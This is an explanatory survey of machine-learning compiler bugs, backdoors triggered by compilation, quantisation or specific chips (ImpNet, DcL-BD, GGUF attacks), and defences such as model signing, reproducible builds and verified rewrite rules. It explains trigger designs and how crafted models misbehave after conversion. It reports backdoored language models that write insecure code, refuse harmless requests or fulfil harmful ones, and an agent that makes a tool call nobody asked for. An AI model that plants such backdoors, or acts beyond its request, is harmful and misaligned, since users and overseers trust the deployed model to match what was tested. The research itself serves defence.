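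In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 123 bugs, all in TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that turns a Python program into a graph. Language models summarised the bug reports and people checked the summaries. Of these bugs, 88 caused crashes, 28 caused wrong results and 7 made the program take too long. Python lets programmers define what "equals" means for their own kinds of object. In one bug, TorchDynamo ignored such a definition, so a test for "not equal" gave the wrong answer.

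Yuan and colleagues also had a language model write 170 new tests based on the causes they had identified. The tests exposed 23 new bugs, and developers had confirmed 15 of them when the team reported its results. The team found that developers often fixed only the reported case. For example, they fixed one of three new bugs with the same cause and left the other two.

Both studies probably undercount silent errors, because people can only report errors they notice. Both teams also took their bugs from the same public list over partly overlapping periods, so they may have counted some of the same ones. Their results agree, but they aren't independent.

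Machine learning compilers also depend on the ordinary compilers beneath them. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026), Justin Lebar, who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, describes testing two of these with AI tools. In three days, a fuzzer written by a language model found 40 programs that NVIDIA's low-level compiler translated wrongly, although some probably shared a cause. He then spent more than $10,000 in an afternoon on agents that read LLVM's source code and reported hundreds of plausible bugs.

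Lebar had checked only a small part of that list, and he warns that the agents were sometimes wrong and that their findings were on average less serious than the fuzzer's. One finding he checked worried him. LLVM could split a memory write that must happen all at once into two, so another part of the program could occasionally read a half-finished value. A company that verified every step of its machine learning compiler would still be exposed to an error like this.

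### When is a wrong result a security flaw?

A correctness bug is also a security bug when an attacker can trigger it and gain something from it. Suppose a compiler bug makes the lesion app label a lesion "harmless" whenever the photograph has a pure white strip along one edge. Someone who wanted to deceive an insurer could add the strip, much like the blue sticker that triggers a backdoor. Retraining the model might not help, because the bug is in the compiler, not the weights.

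The harm a bug does also depends on the product. A bug that slightly reorders a list of suggested films is a nuisance, but the same bug in a classifier that screens emails for prompt injection could let an attack through.

Some of the bugs in these studies look easier to exploit than others. Li and colleagues found that 13 of the 23 bugs in low-level code generation depended on extreme values, which an attacker who controls a model's input may be able to supply. Other bugs occur only if the model's program uses an unusual feature, which an outsider can't add. Anthropic's bug depended on batch size, which a single user can influence only indirectly. Anthropic attributes the whole incident to faults in its own infrastructure.

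Attackers have long used errors in memory addresses to read private data or take control of ordinary software. Cano and colleagues cite such errors as an example of what makes compiled code crash, but they don't investigate whether anyone could exploit them.

Official records don't settle the matter either. MITRE's *CVE-2025-46150* (2025), an entry in the main public catalogue of security flaws, covers a torch.compile bug that gave inconsistent results for an operation used to shrink image data. The entry doesn't describe how an attacker would benefit. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-46150* (2025) gives the bug a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10, based on a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. These ratings seem reversed, since the known effect is a wrong result, not a leak. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46150* (2025) includes an assessment that found no exploitation. Many of the 116 bugs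 that Li and colleagues studied had similar effects, so whether a bug appears in the catalogue may depend more on who reported it than on how dangerous it is.

None of these studies tested whether an outsider could trigger a bug in a working product, so we can't infer the number of security flaws from their bug totals. Lebar's experience suggests that finding a miscompilation no longer takes a specialist team. An attacker could use the same tools and keep the results secret, but would still need to find a bug that affected the target product. The studies also cover only accidental errors, not models that an attacker designs to misbehave once compiled.

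## Can compilation put a backdoor into a sound model?

An attacker can use a compiler to backdoor a model in two ways. One is to tamper with the compiler so that it adds a backdoor to every model it compiles, even a sound one. The other is to publish a model that behaves well until an unmodified compiler slightly changes its arithmetic. In both cases the victim tests the model, finds nothing wrong, compiles it and ships a compiled model with a backdoor that a trigger activates. The two attacks require different access and different defences.

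### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known since at least 1984 that a compiler can add a backdoor to a program. That year Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, published the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, in which he described a compiler that detects when it is compiling Unix's login program and adds a backdoor. Reading the login program's source code won't reveal the backdoor, because it exists only in the compiled program.

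A careful reader could still find the malicious code in the compiler's source, so Thompson added another trick. The compiler also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and copies both tricks into that version. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source. A programmer who rebuilds the compiler from this clean source still has to use the old compiler, which inserts both tricks again.

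Reading source code therefore can't prove that a compiled program is safe. Clifford, Shumailov, Anderson and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to machine learning in *ImpNet*. They did not need the self-copying trick because they expected most users not to check the compiler at all.

### A backdoor that the compiler adds

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways in which their attack, ImpNet, could reach a victim:

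- The victim downloads a model that the attacker has already compiled. The attacker could plant an older kind of backdoor just as easily here, but ImpNet is harder to detect.
- The victim compiles the model with a program or an online service that the attacker controls. Many people install a compiler as a finished program and never compare it with its source code.
- The attacker offers new code to an honest compiler project, for instance to support a new chip, and hides the attack in it. Success depends on how closely the project's maintainers read what they accept.

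To test the idea, the team altered TVM so that it added a few operations to the model's graph. These operations output 1 if they detect the trigger in the input and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by that number selects either the attacker's answer or the model's own.

The extra operations don't exist until the compiler runs, so nobody can find them by inspecting the training data, the weights or the model's design. If somebody compiled the lesion model this way, the photographs, the dermatologists' labels and the training record would all be genuine. Retraining wouldn't help, because the compiler would add the same operations to the new version.

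As with the blue sticker, testing the compiled model would reveal the backdoor only if a test input happened to contain the trigger, and ImpNet's triggers make this very unlikely. Each trigger requires some value, no matter which, to recur at certain positions in the input and be absent from certain others. In text, the value can be the word "and", so that the trigger is the spacing between successive "and"s. In one demonstration, a filter for harmful content flagged a threat to blow up buses but passed a similar threat with its "and"s at the right intervals. The attacker can also create the pattern by inserting invisible characters into any existing text.

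In images, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Each pixel's red, green and blue values either match the patch's average colour or differ from it by one step, too little for a person to see. The team hid one such patch on a cat's paw.

Clifford and colleagues measure the difficulty of guessing a trigger in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions a defender who knows the style would have to get right. A picture trigger has one bit for each colour value in the patch:

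10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits

That allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, far too many to search. The text trigger in their example has seven gaps, each between one and nine words or parts of words:

log₂(9⁷) ≈ 22 bits

The team searched a copy of Wikipedia for this trigger and found no match, so it would probably never appear in test data by accident. A deliberate search could find it, because there are only 9⁷ possible patterns, or about 4.8 million (22 bits). A defender who knew the style and could test 1,000 texts a second would try them all in about 80 minutes. Clifford and colleagues claim only that 22 bits would stop a casual defender.

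ImpNet worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. Most earlier backdoors did slightly worse. BadNets, a well-known attack that poisons the training data, averaged 93 per cent success and reduced accuracy by 2.4 per cent, although the tests used different models and data. ImpNet's perfect score is unsurprising because it makes an exact comparison, as a program does when checking a password, whereas a model learns an ordinary backdoor imperfectly from examples.

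### Which defences work against it?

The attack leaves traces in the compiled code. Clifford and colleagues infected BERT, a small language model, and used a reverse-engineering tool to turn the compiled file back into readable code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a section of 12,000, in a file of several tens of thousands. It also called three functions whose names hinted at what they did. But 114 other functions in the file had no meaningful names, so an attacker who distributes the compiled file could remove these three names without making the file look odd. The team thinks detecting the backdoor from the compiled file is generally impractical unless the defender already knows exactly what to look for.

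They also considered the defences other researchers had proposed against backdoors and added three of their own, the last three in the table.

| Defence | Effect on ImpNet |
|---|---|
| Compress each input or add noise to it | Can destroy this trigger, but may reduce accuracy, and an attacker could design a sturdier one |
| Repair the weights | None, because the weights are clean |
| Search the model for a trigger or other signs of a backdoor | None, because the uncompiled model has none and the trigger is too hard to guess |
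| Remove poisoned training data or limit its effect | None, because the data are clean |
| Reject suspicious inputs while the model is in use | Little in existing forms, which expect odd-looking triggers or altered weights |
| Certified defences, which add noise in training and sometimes in use | None from the noise in training; the noise in use works as in the first row |
| Watch the output of each layer while the model runs | The attacker's code could disguise those outputs |
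| Change the model in ways that shouldn't matter and compare the results | Finds compiler bugs but not a hidden trigger |
| Sign the model cryptographically | Shows who supplied the model, not whether their compiler was honest |
| Run the model twice, once with faint noise added | Would probably expose this trigger, at twice the cost |
| Audit the compiler's source code | Could find code slipped into an honest project, but only line by line |
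| Compile each layer separately | Makes the attack harder, but one layer could pass the trigger on to the next |

Running the model twice, once with added noise, looks like the most useful defence for a product like the lesion app. The noise would destroy the trigger in that run, so completely different answers from the two runs would be a warning. The company would have to keep the runs separate, because a malicious compiler given both as one program could put the backdoor into the combined version. Each photograph would also take twice as long to process. The defence works only until the attacker finds a trigger that survives noise.

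Source audits are of limited help. Automatic tools look for known kinds of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, but the malicious code does something the user doesn't want without making any of these mistakes. To find it, a person would have to read every line and ask why it was there, which Clifford and colleagues say people rarely do for tools this complicated.

They advise users of safety-critical models to refuse precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. This may not always be possible, for instance if a phone's chip needs its maker's own compiler. The lesion company would then have to either trust that compiler or not use the chip. The team believes the only complete remedy is provenance that covers compilation as well as training.

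### An honest compiler and a crafted model

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether an attacker could get a similar result from a compiler that nobody had altered. They began by defining what it would mean for a compiler to preserve a classifier. Suppose *M* is the original model, *C* the compiled one and *x* an input. The models give a score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score wins. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of equivalence:

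- **Semantic equivalence** means that *M*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every possible input. All the scores are identical.
- **Decision equivalence** means that the highest-scoring answer is the same for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
- **Observable decision equivalence** means that the highest-scoring answer is the same for every input in some limited set that somebody has tested.

They tested torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime with three image classifiers, on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip. With 100 random test pictures in each case, compilation always changed the scores slightly, because of rounding, but never changed the answer. The largest differences in scores ranged from about a millionth to less than a hundred-billionth. The compilers therefore lacked semantic equivalence but had observable decision equivalence.

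Developers want decision equivalence, meaning that the compiled model makes the same decision as the original on every input. Testing can't establish this because there are too many inputs to check. Even the smallest pictures in the study, which were 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value, have 256³⁰⁷² possible versions. An attacker needs the two models to disagree on only a few of these, and can design the original model so that they do once it is compiled.

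The attack, called DcL-BD, uses an activation layer, a component found throughout most neural networks. The most common kind passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a tiny change in a number near the cut-off can decide whether the layer passes on anything. Suppose that for a picture with the trigger, the original model calculates 2.000000 and the compiled model 2.000001. If the cut-off is 2.0000005, the original passes on nothing and the compiled version passes on a faint signal. The attacker has trained the rest of the model to respond to that signal with an answer of the attacker's choice. Pictures without the trigger stay below the cut-off in both versions.

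The attacker acts as an ordinary publisher of models. They need enough data and computing power to train a model, and a website where the victim might download it. In the main version of the attack, they also know which compiler the victim will use and have a copy, which is easy to get if the compiler is free to download. They don't need access to the victim's computers, but they or an accomplice must later supply an input that contains the trigger.

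Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with the same three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than guessing would, about 10 per cent of the time for models with ten possible answers and 1 per cent for those with a hundred. The team ran four backdoor detectors, only before compilation, and these gave the models scores much like those of clean ones. At least one of the detectors works by measuring how a model's answers change when the input changes, so a defender could also try it on the compiled version.

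The abstract reports a 100 per cent success rate after compilation, but in the full results the rate ranged from 96.64 to 100 per cent over the 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware. Four results were around 97 per cent, all for the same model, and the others were above 99.8. The abstract also reports that the original and compiled models agreed on all ordinary pictures, but the full results show agreement of 99.91 to 100 per cent, which means that up to about 9 ordinary pictures in 10,000 got a different answer after compilation. Clean models changed their answers on up to 6 in 10,000, so a developer who compared the original and compiled versions would see nothing unusual.

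The corrections don't make the attack much less dangerous. The crafted models were up to three percentage points less accurate than clean ones, which might help a defender more, but a victim with only the crafted model would have nothing to compare it with.

The attack also worked with two more compilers and on two language models, where it succeeded 99 per cent of the time. When the victim used a compiler or chip that the attacker hadn't prepared for, success varied widely. The backdoor in one model prepared with ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor worked in every other setting, but others transferred less well. The attacker can also deliberately limit the backdoor to one setting. In one test, it worked 99.79 per cent of the time with torch.compile on a graphics chip and no better than chance in the five other settings. A laboratory that tested such a model with a different compiler would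 not find the backdoor, even if it had the trigger.

Further training weakens the backdoor. For two models with ten possible answers, it cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 24 and 18 per cent, where guessing would give 10. For a model with a hundred answers, the rate fell from 99.99 to 4.78 per cent, where guessing would give about 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that further training is not a sufficient defence, which is true if the attacker can try repeatedly. But the lesion company already retrains its downloaded model on dermatologists' photographs, and this would remove much of such a backdoor even if the company didn't know it was there.

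### Do popular models already have triggers?

The crafted model is arguably not sound, since the attacker built it to change when compiled. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested models that nobody had prepared. They used torch.compile to compile 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face for a graphics chip, including one from Microsoft with more than 220 million downloads. In 31 of them, they report "natural triggers", patterns that make the compiled model's predictions differ from the original's.

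The team tested natural models on inputs it had made for the purpose. They started with photographs and used the model's gradients to alter each one until the two highest scores were nearly equal. Almost any difference in rounding can then change the answer. They kept the inputs on which the compiled model gave a different answer. They then replaced the less important parts of each picture with random values, continuing as long as the remaining parts still changed the answer at least 80 per cent of the time.

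This last step shows more than a single accidental tie, because the same pattern works with many different surroundings. But the patterns are large. In one example, the team could replace 25,373 pixels. If the picture had the usual 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all), the trigger covered about half of it, which is too much to put on a sticker.

The attacker also gains little, because the compiled model switches to whichever answer was nearly tied for first. Someone who has the model's gradients and can alter half a picture could more easily make an ordinary adversarial example, which moves the picture well past the point where the two answers tie, works with or without compilation and can target a particular answer. A natural trigger would be more useful to someone who wanted the tested and deployed versions to disagree, for example so that an investigator could not reproduce a fault.

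The 31 models are good evidence that compilers don't guarantee decision equivalence, even for widely used models. They aren't evidence that 31 per cent of popular models contain a usable backdoor, or that ordinary photographs trigger one. The team's earlier test with ordinary pictures found no changed answers. Chen and colleagues cite the number of downloads as a reason for concern, but downloads don't measure how many users face an attacker able to feed the model pictures that change its answers. The experiment also used only one compiler on one kind of chip.

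### Backdoors that quantisation activates

Quantisation changes a model far more than reordering a few additions does, which gives an attacker more room. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of some step *s*:

ŵ = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

If quantisation rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, then 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore become the same quantised model, even though they can behave differently before rounding. An attacker can look for a well-behaved model among those that round to a malicious one. The victim tests the well-behaved model, quantises it and gets the malicious one.

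Researchers had demonstrated this on image classifiers by 2021. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues extended it to language models, for simple kinds of quantisation in which the attacker can calculate exactly how far each weight can move. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked GGUF, a format that people commonly use to run language models on their own computers. More than 70,000 models on Hugging Face use the kind of GGUF quantisation they attacked. This method sets its steps to suit each block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. The team found that rough limits on how far each weight could move were enough for the attack to work, because most weights still rounded as intended.

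They tested three language models and nine GGUF formats. In one test, the models wrote programs and an automatic checker looked for security flaws. Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detectable flaws 71.5 per cent of the time. The attacked version scored almost 100 per cent at full precision, so anyone choosing a model for secure programming would have preferred it. After quantisation to a format the attacker had targeted, it scored between 13.5 and 20 per cent. A single model built to target all nine formats scored between 11 and 44 per cent, depending on the format.

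The team also tried other kinds of misbehaviour. One attacked model mentioned McDonald's in less than 1 per cent of its answers at full precision and in up to 87 per cent after quantisation. Another refused 22 to 29 per cent of harmless requests, up from under 2 per cent before. In a test on four smaller models, the models fulfilled 0 to 15 per cent of harmful requests before quantisation and 75 to 94 per cent after it.

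The person who quantises the model may not know about the attack. Volunteers often convert popular models to GGUF and upload the results for others. A volunteer could convert the attacker's model with an ordinary conversion program, and everyone who downloaded the result would get the malicious version from someone they had good reason to trust.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, applied the method to translation. They trained two models to translate military messages from English into Ukrainian and to swap words such as "enemy" and "ally". Neither model swapped any of these terms at full precision. After quantisation, they swapped 56 to 85 per cent, depending on the model and the quantisation method. The messages were artificial and followed templates, which probably made the swap easier to learn than with real radio traffic.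 Dardini and colleagues also concede that a loss of 5 to 6 points in a standard measure of translation quality might reveal the attack.

An insider knows how the victim will quantise the model, but an outsider has to guess, and a wrong guess can weaken the attack. An attack prepared for one 8-bit method swapped 84 per cent of the terms when the victim used that method, 46 per cent with one 4-bit method and 5 per cent with two other 4-bit methods. In the second translation model, it swapped no more than about 6 per cent with any of the three 4-bit methods. A victim who chose an unusual method would therefore have some protection, but could not rely on it.

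An agent can do more harm than a translator. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent asked to calculate the return on an investment. At 16 bits per weight, it called the right tool and stopped. At 4 bits, it called the right tool and then a second one that nobody had asked for, presented as a diagnostic report. It did this in all ten runs at 4 bits and in none of the ten at 16. The experimenters had set randomness to zero, so the ten runs were nearly identical. They show that the change in behavior was reliable for that request but are weak evidence about other requests.

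None of these attacks on language models needs a trigger in the input. This makes them easier to spread, because the attacker never has to contact the victim again, but also easier to catch. A company will see the misbehaviour if it tests the quantised model as well as the original and its tests cover the right subject. Quantisation can also activate a backdoor that still waits for a trigger, which ordinary tests would miss. This second kind of attack is more worrying for the lesion app. Clifford and colleagues cite an earlier example against image classifiers, with a success rate of 99.7 per cent.

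Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them can also disrupt the attack, since some weights then round differently. Egashira and colleagues found an amount that restored the security of the code without doing much harm to the model. But the right amount for one model was ten times the amount for another, and they had to find it by trial. A defender who doesn't know what the attack does can't measure its success rate while adjusting the noise. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes a defence for this situation that uses harmless inputs to examine how quantisation changes the model's internal calculations, then tries to repair those changes.

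### Backdoors that depend on the chip

The same model in the same format can give slightly different results on different chips, because each chip groups additions to suit its circuits. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the exact answer is 1. Nvidia's A100 chip calculated 0.99999994, and its newer H100 calculated 0.99999905.

Their attacker wants one particular input to get different answers on two chips. For example, a victim might use a cheap chip for development and a more powerful one in the finished product. The product would then give the wrong answer, but an engineer who checked the same input on a development machine would get the right one. The attacker first changes the model so that it nearly ties between two answers on the chosen input, and then makes further tiny changes until the chips disagree. The input can be any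 picture the attacker picks beforehand, and it needs no special pattern.

The team tried this on three image classifiers and five Nvidia devices. It worked at least 94 per cent of the time for almost every combination. The exception was a pair of devices that used the same chip and gave identical results with one of the classifiers. The altered models kept a median of 99.8 per cent of their original performance. The attack could also single out one of the five devices, with success rates from 64 to 99 per cent.

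The attacker must choose the triggering inputs in advance, which severely limits the attack. The success rate stayed above 50 per cent with up to four chosen inputs in a single model, but the attack became ineffective with more. A chosen input must also reach the model almost unchanged. The backdoor still worked after changes of up to about 1,000 units in the last place, the smallest steps the number format can record, but weakened rapidly beyond that. In a bright pixel of an ordinary photograph, one level of brightness is about 65,000 such steps, so a new photograph of the same mole would almost certainly not trigger the backdoor in the lesion app. The attacker would need to submit the exact file, which may be realistic for a website that accepts uploads but is much less so for an app that uses the camera.

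Further training removes nearly all of these backdoors. After one small adjustment with clean data, 6 per cent of them remained in one classifier and less than 1 per cent in the other two. Accidental changes removed them less reliably. Processing several inputs together disabled the backdoor on some devices but not others, and running parts of the model at lower precision left between 10 and 25 per cent of the backdoors working.

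### What each attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | What activates the backdoor | Would tests with ordinary inputs on the final version show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpNet | The compiler, part of its code, or the compiled file | How the product prepares its inputs | A trigger in the input | No |
| DcL-BD | A model that the victim downloads | Preferably the compiler and type of hardware | Compilation, then a trigger in the input | No |
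| Quantisation attacks on language models | A model that the victim, or a volunteer, downloads | The likely methods of quantisation | Quantisation alone | Often, if they cover the right subject |
| Hardware-triggered | A model that the victim downloads | The victim's chips and the exact input | The chosen input on a particular chip | Only if they include that input |

ImpNet requires the most access, because the attacker must change a compiler, and its maintainers or many users might notice. But one success could affect every model that passes through the compiler. The other attacks take little effort, since the attacker only has to publish a model and wait for someone to use it, but each success affects only the people who choose that model and process it in roughly the way the attacker expected.

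None of these papers describes anyone using such a backdoor outside research, and Dardini and colleagues state that they did not measure how common the attacks are. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because the attacks are designed to pass the tests most people run. But Apruzzese and colleagues' economic argument also applies here, because hiding ordinary malicious code in a model file is much simpler than training a model around a compiler's rounding errors. A subtle backdoor would be worth the effort mainly for someone attacking a valuable target that scans its files, tests its models and then trusts the result.

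The lesion company has some protection against crafted models because it retrains what it downloads. It could add more by testing the quantised and compiled version that it ships. A malicious compiler would defeat both measures, because it acts after the retraining and ordinary test photographs don't trigger its backdoor. The torchtriton attack showed that criminals can get malicious code into developers' tools, but that code did not tamper with models.

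## How can anyone check that the deployed model is the one that was built?

The lesion company can train and test its model carefully and still ship a different one. Someone could replace the finished file on the download server. Someone with access to the build machine could compile a different model. Even if the right machine compiles the right model, the compiler could change the model's answers. The company therefore needs to know whether the file came from the claimed source, whether the claimed process produced it, and whether it computes the intended function. A check for one of these may not cover the other two.

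| Method | What it does | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Confirms that the holder of a certain key approved exactly these files | Source |
| Bill of materials | Lists the product's components | Process, if the list is honest |
| Build attestation | Records, over a signature, how a build system made a file | Process, if the build system is honest |
| Reproducible build | Lets someone else repeat the build and compare the files | Process |
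| Proof of rewrite rules | Shows that particular steps a compiler takes never change the result | Function, for those steps |
| Translation validation | Proves that one compiled program matches its source | Function, for that program |
| Output comparison | Runs two versions on the same inputs | Function, for those inputs |

### Signatures

A publisher who signs models has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signing software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the private key. A user's software computes the hashes again from the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key. If someone has altered even one weight, the hash of that file no longer matches the manifest, and if they have also altered the manifest to fit, the signature check fails.

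The user still has to know who owns the signing key. Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties a temporary key to the publisher's login identity and records the signature in a public log, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). An impostor can produce a valid signature with their own account, so the user must specify the expected identity, as in the verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Publishers who prefer to manage their own keys can use a plain key or a certificate, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

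Google (2025) argues that models need signatures because nobody can tell by inspecting a model's weights whether an attacker has tampered with them. In April 2025, a group from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced version 1.0 of a tool for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, the Open Source Security Foundation presented the matching specification, OpenSSF Model Signing. The signature covers a manifest of every file in the model bundle and is stored in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model (OpenSSF, 2025).

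NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted the specification too. A signature protects users only if their software checks it, and checking is less common than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcement remains manual when serving software downloads a model.

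It also protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings files that deployers had left unsigned. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would stop the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open model hubs. In the lesion app, a small text file might map output 0 to "harmless" and output 1 to "see a doctor". Swapping the two labels would reverse every answer without changing the weights.

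### A signed file from a compromised compiler

Suppose the company has installed a tampered compiler that adds a backdoor, as in the ImpNet attack. The company checks the signature on its trained weights, which is valid because nobody has altered the weights. The compiler then adds the backdoor, and the company hashes, signs and releases the compiled file. Every later check succeeds despite the backdoor, because the file is the one the company signed.

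Quantisation creates the same problem even when nobody has attacked the company. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that model providers sign full-precision weights, while many people run quantised files that third parties made from those weights. The third party can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who made it, and an attacker could just as validly sign a backdoored version. To check that a quantised file came from the original weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the results.

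Every conversion also needs a new hash and a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) considers it impractical to hash the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte, on CPUs at every stage. Hashing a lesion classifier small enough for a phone would take only a moment.

### Records of how a file was made

A bill of materials for a model might list its starting weights, datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, has a version for machine learning called ML-BOM. A bill of materials helps a company find out whether a newly reported flaw affects its product, but it doesn't show that the developer used the listed components as claimed.

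A build attestation goes further. Under SLSA, a framework for software supply chains, the build system records its own identity, the instructions and parameters it followed, and the hashes of the components it used. If the lesion company's compiler were malicious, an accurate attestation would list that compiler's hash. Nobody would notice anything wrong at first, but once somebody discovered that this version of the compiler was malicious, the company could identify every release built with it. An attacker who controlled the build system and its signing key could still write a false attestation.

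Liu and Tsai examined several specifications for recording how people make models. None requires the publisher to tie a quantised file to the calibration data, which the quantiser uses to identify the weights that matter most. One draft records a hash of the quantisation program, but someone with a different computer can't work out from the hash how to build an equivalent program.

### Repeating the build

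Reproducible builds let people test a released file instead of trusting the record of how it was built. An independent person compiles the same source and checks that the result matches the released file bit for bit. The developers of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, spent about a decade removing differences between builds caused by things like timestamps and folder names. Over 96 per cent of the packages in one Debian release now pass continuous rebuild tests.

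Liu and Tsai looked for the same property in 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. Every repository lacked a record of the build environment, which includes the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. GGUF has no field for this information, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the description pages. Nineteen gave the version of the quantisation program, and none named the compiler or the processor.

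The weights and calibration data were available for 148 of the 198, so the team tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They matched one using only the published information. They matched seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor after supplying two missing facts: which number format the publisher had used for each part of the model, and whether the quantisation program had combined multiplication and addition into a single operation, called a fused multiply-add.

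A fused multiply-add rounds once, whereas separate operations round twice. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Separate operations round it to 1.51 before subtracting and give 0, while a fused operation subtracts first and gives 0.0029. Quantisation programs use such calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights, so a difference in rounding can change the scale and therefore the stored numbers.

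By default, the quantisation program fused these operations on one of the two types of computer tested but not the other. In a separate test, turning fusion off made all four formats match across both types. Turning it off did not measurably change how well the model predicted text, though only one model was checked.

The eighth file came from an older version of the program that adapted itself to the processor, and none of six attempts reproduced it. The team also recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the text the publisher had used, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005 per cent, yet using the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 arrays. Publishers therefore need to supply the statistics themselves. All the trial repositories came from one publisher, so the success rate may not hold for others.

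A verifier could save time by recomputing only randomly chosen blocks, but this works badly against small changes. If an attacker altered 1,000 blocks in a million, checking about 3,000 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but the verifier would have to check 950,000 for the same chance of finding a single altered block.

A rebuild can match the deployed file exactly and still contain the same attack. If the lesion company had downloaded a tampered copy of an honest compiler, someone with a clean copy would get a different file and expose the tampering. But if the attacker had put the backdoor in the compiler's official source, everyone would build the same backdoored file. A model crafted to misbehave after honest compilation, as in DcL-BD, would also pass, because the rebuild would reproduce the misbehaviour. Liu and Tsai exclude malicious starting weights from their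 protocol for this reason.

### Proving that compilation preserves the function

A proof can cover every input, including triggers that nobody has thought of. In translation validation, a separate program compares the source and output of one particular compilation and tries to prove that they compute the same function. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman described the method under that name in 1998. If ImpNet had added its trigger detector to the lesion model, the proof would fail, because the source and compiled models would give different answers when the trigger is present.

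Proving this for a whole model is hard, so researchers have also tried to prove that the compiler's individual steps are correct. XLA's algebraic simplifier repeatedly replaces part of a model's graph with one that takes less computation and should give the same result. Each replacement follows a rewrite rule. Under one simple rule, if a model pads the start of an array with *l*₁ zeros and then with *l*₂ more, the compiler can pad it once with *l*₁ + *l*₂ zeros.

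For example, padding [5, 7] by 1 gives [0, 5, 7], and padding that by 2 gives [0, 0, 0, 5, 7]. Padding the original by 3 gives the same array. To prove the rule in general, take any position *a* in the result, counting from zero, and call the original array *t*. The two versions give

two steps: *t*[*a* − *l*₂ − *l*₁] if *a* ≥ *l*₂ and *a* − *l*₂ ≥ *l*₁, otherwise 0

one step: *t*[*a* − (*l*₁ + *l*₂)] if *a* ≥ *l*₁ + *l*₂, otherwise 0

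Both read the same element of *t*. Their conditions also agree if *l*₁ is not negative, because *a* ≥ *l*₁ + *l*₂ then guarantees *a* ≥ *l*₂. The rule needs this restriction because XLA allows negative padding, which removes elements. With *l*₁ = −1 and *l*₂ = 1, the two steps turn [5, 7] into [7] and then [0, 7], but a single step with a total of 0 leaves [5, 7] unchanged.

Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of proof in *TensorRight*. A compiler's rules have to work for arrays of any size and with any number of axes (a row of numbers has one axis, a grid two). A rule can be correct for rows but wrong for grids. In one of the team's examples, one side of the rule keeps the first half of an array and the other keeps every second element. Both sides then set to zero every element whose position, counting from 0, is at least 1 along every axis. From the row [3, 8, 4, 6], one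 side gets [3, 8] and the other [3, 4], and both end as [3, 0]. In a grid, nothing in the first row is set to zero, because every element there is at position 0 along one axis. If that row began as [3, 8, 4, 6], it would end as [3, 8] on one side and [3, 4] on the other.

For each rule, TensorRight calculates a number *k* such that any counterexample with more than *k* axes could be reduced to one with *k*. For the padding rule, *k* is 2, so once an automatic solver has proved the rule for one and two axes, with arrays of any size, the rule holds for any number of axes.

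The team tried all 175 rules in XLA's simplifier. They could express 121 in TensorRight's language and proved 115 of them correct, 108 in less than a second each. Two earlier systems proved 6 and 16, and only for arrays of limited size. TensorRight also proved a more general version of a padding rule. XLA's programmers had restricted that rule rather than think through the general case, according to their comment in the code.

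Of the 54 rules that TensorRight couldn't express, 29 involve operations that depend on how numbers are arranged in memory. Many of the rest use functions such as logarithms or operations the team hadn't added. Most proofs about sums needed a hint from a person. The proofs cover the rules as the researchers wrote them for TensorRight, so XLA's own code could still contain a mistake. The simplifier is only part of the compiler, and most of the bugs Google found in XLA:TPU were in other parts.

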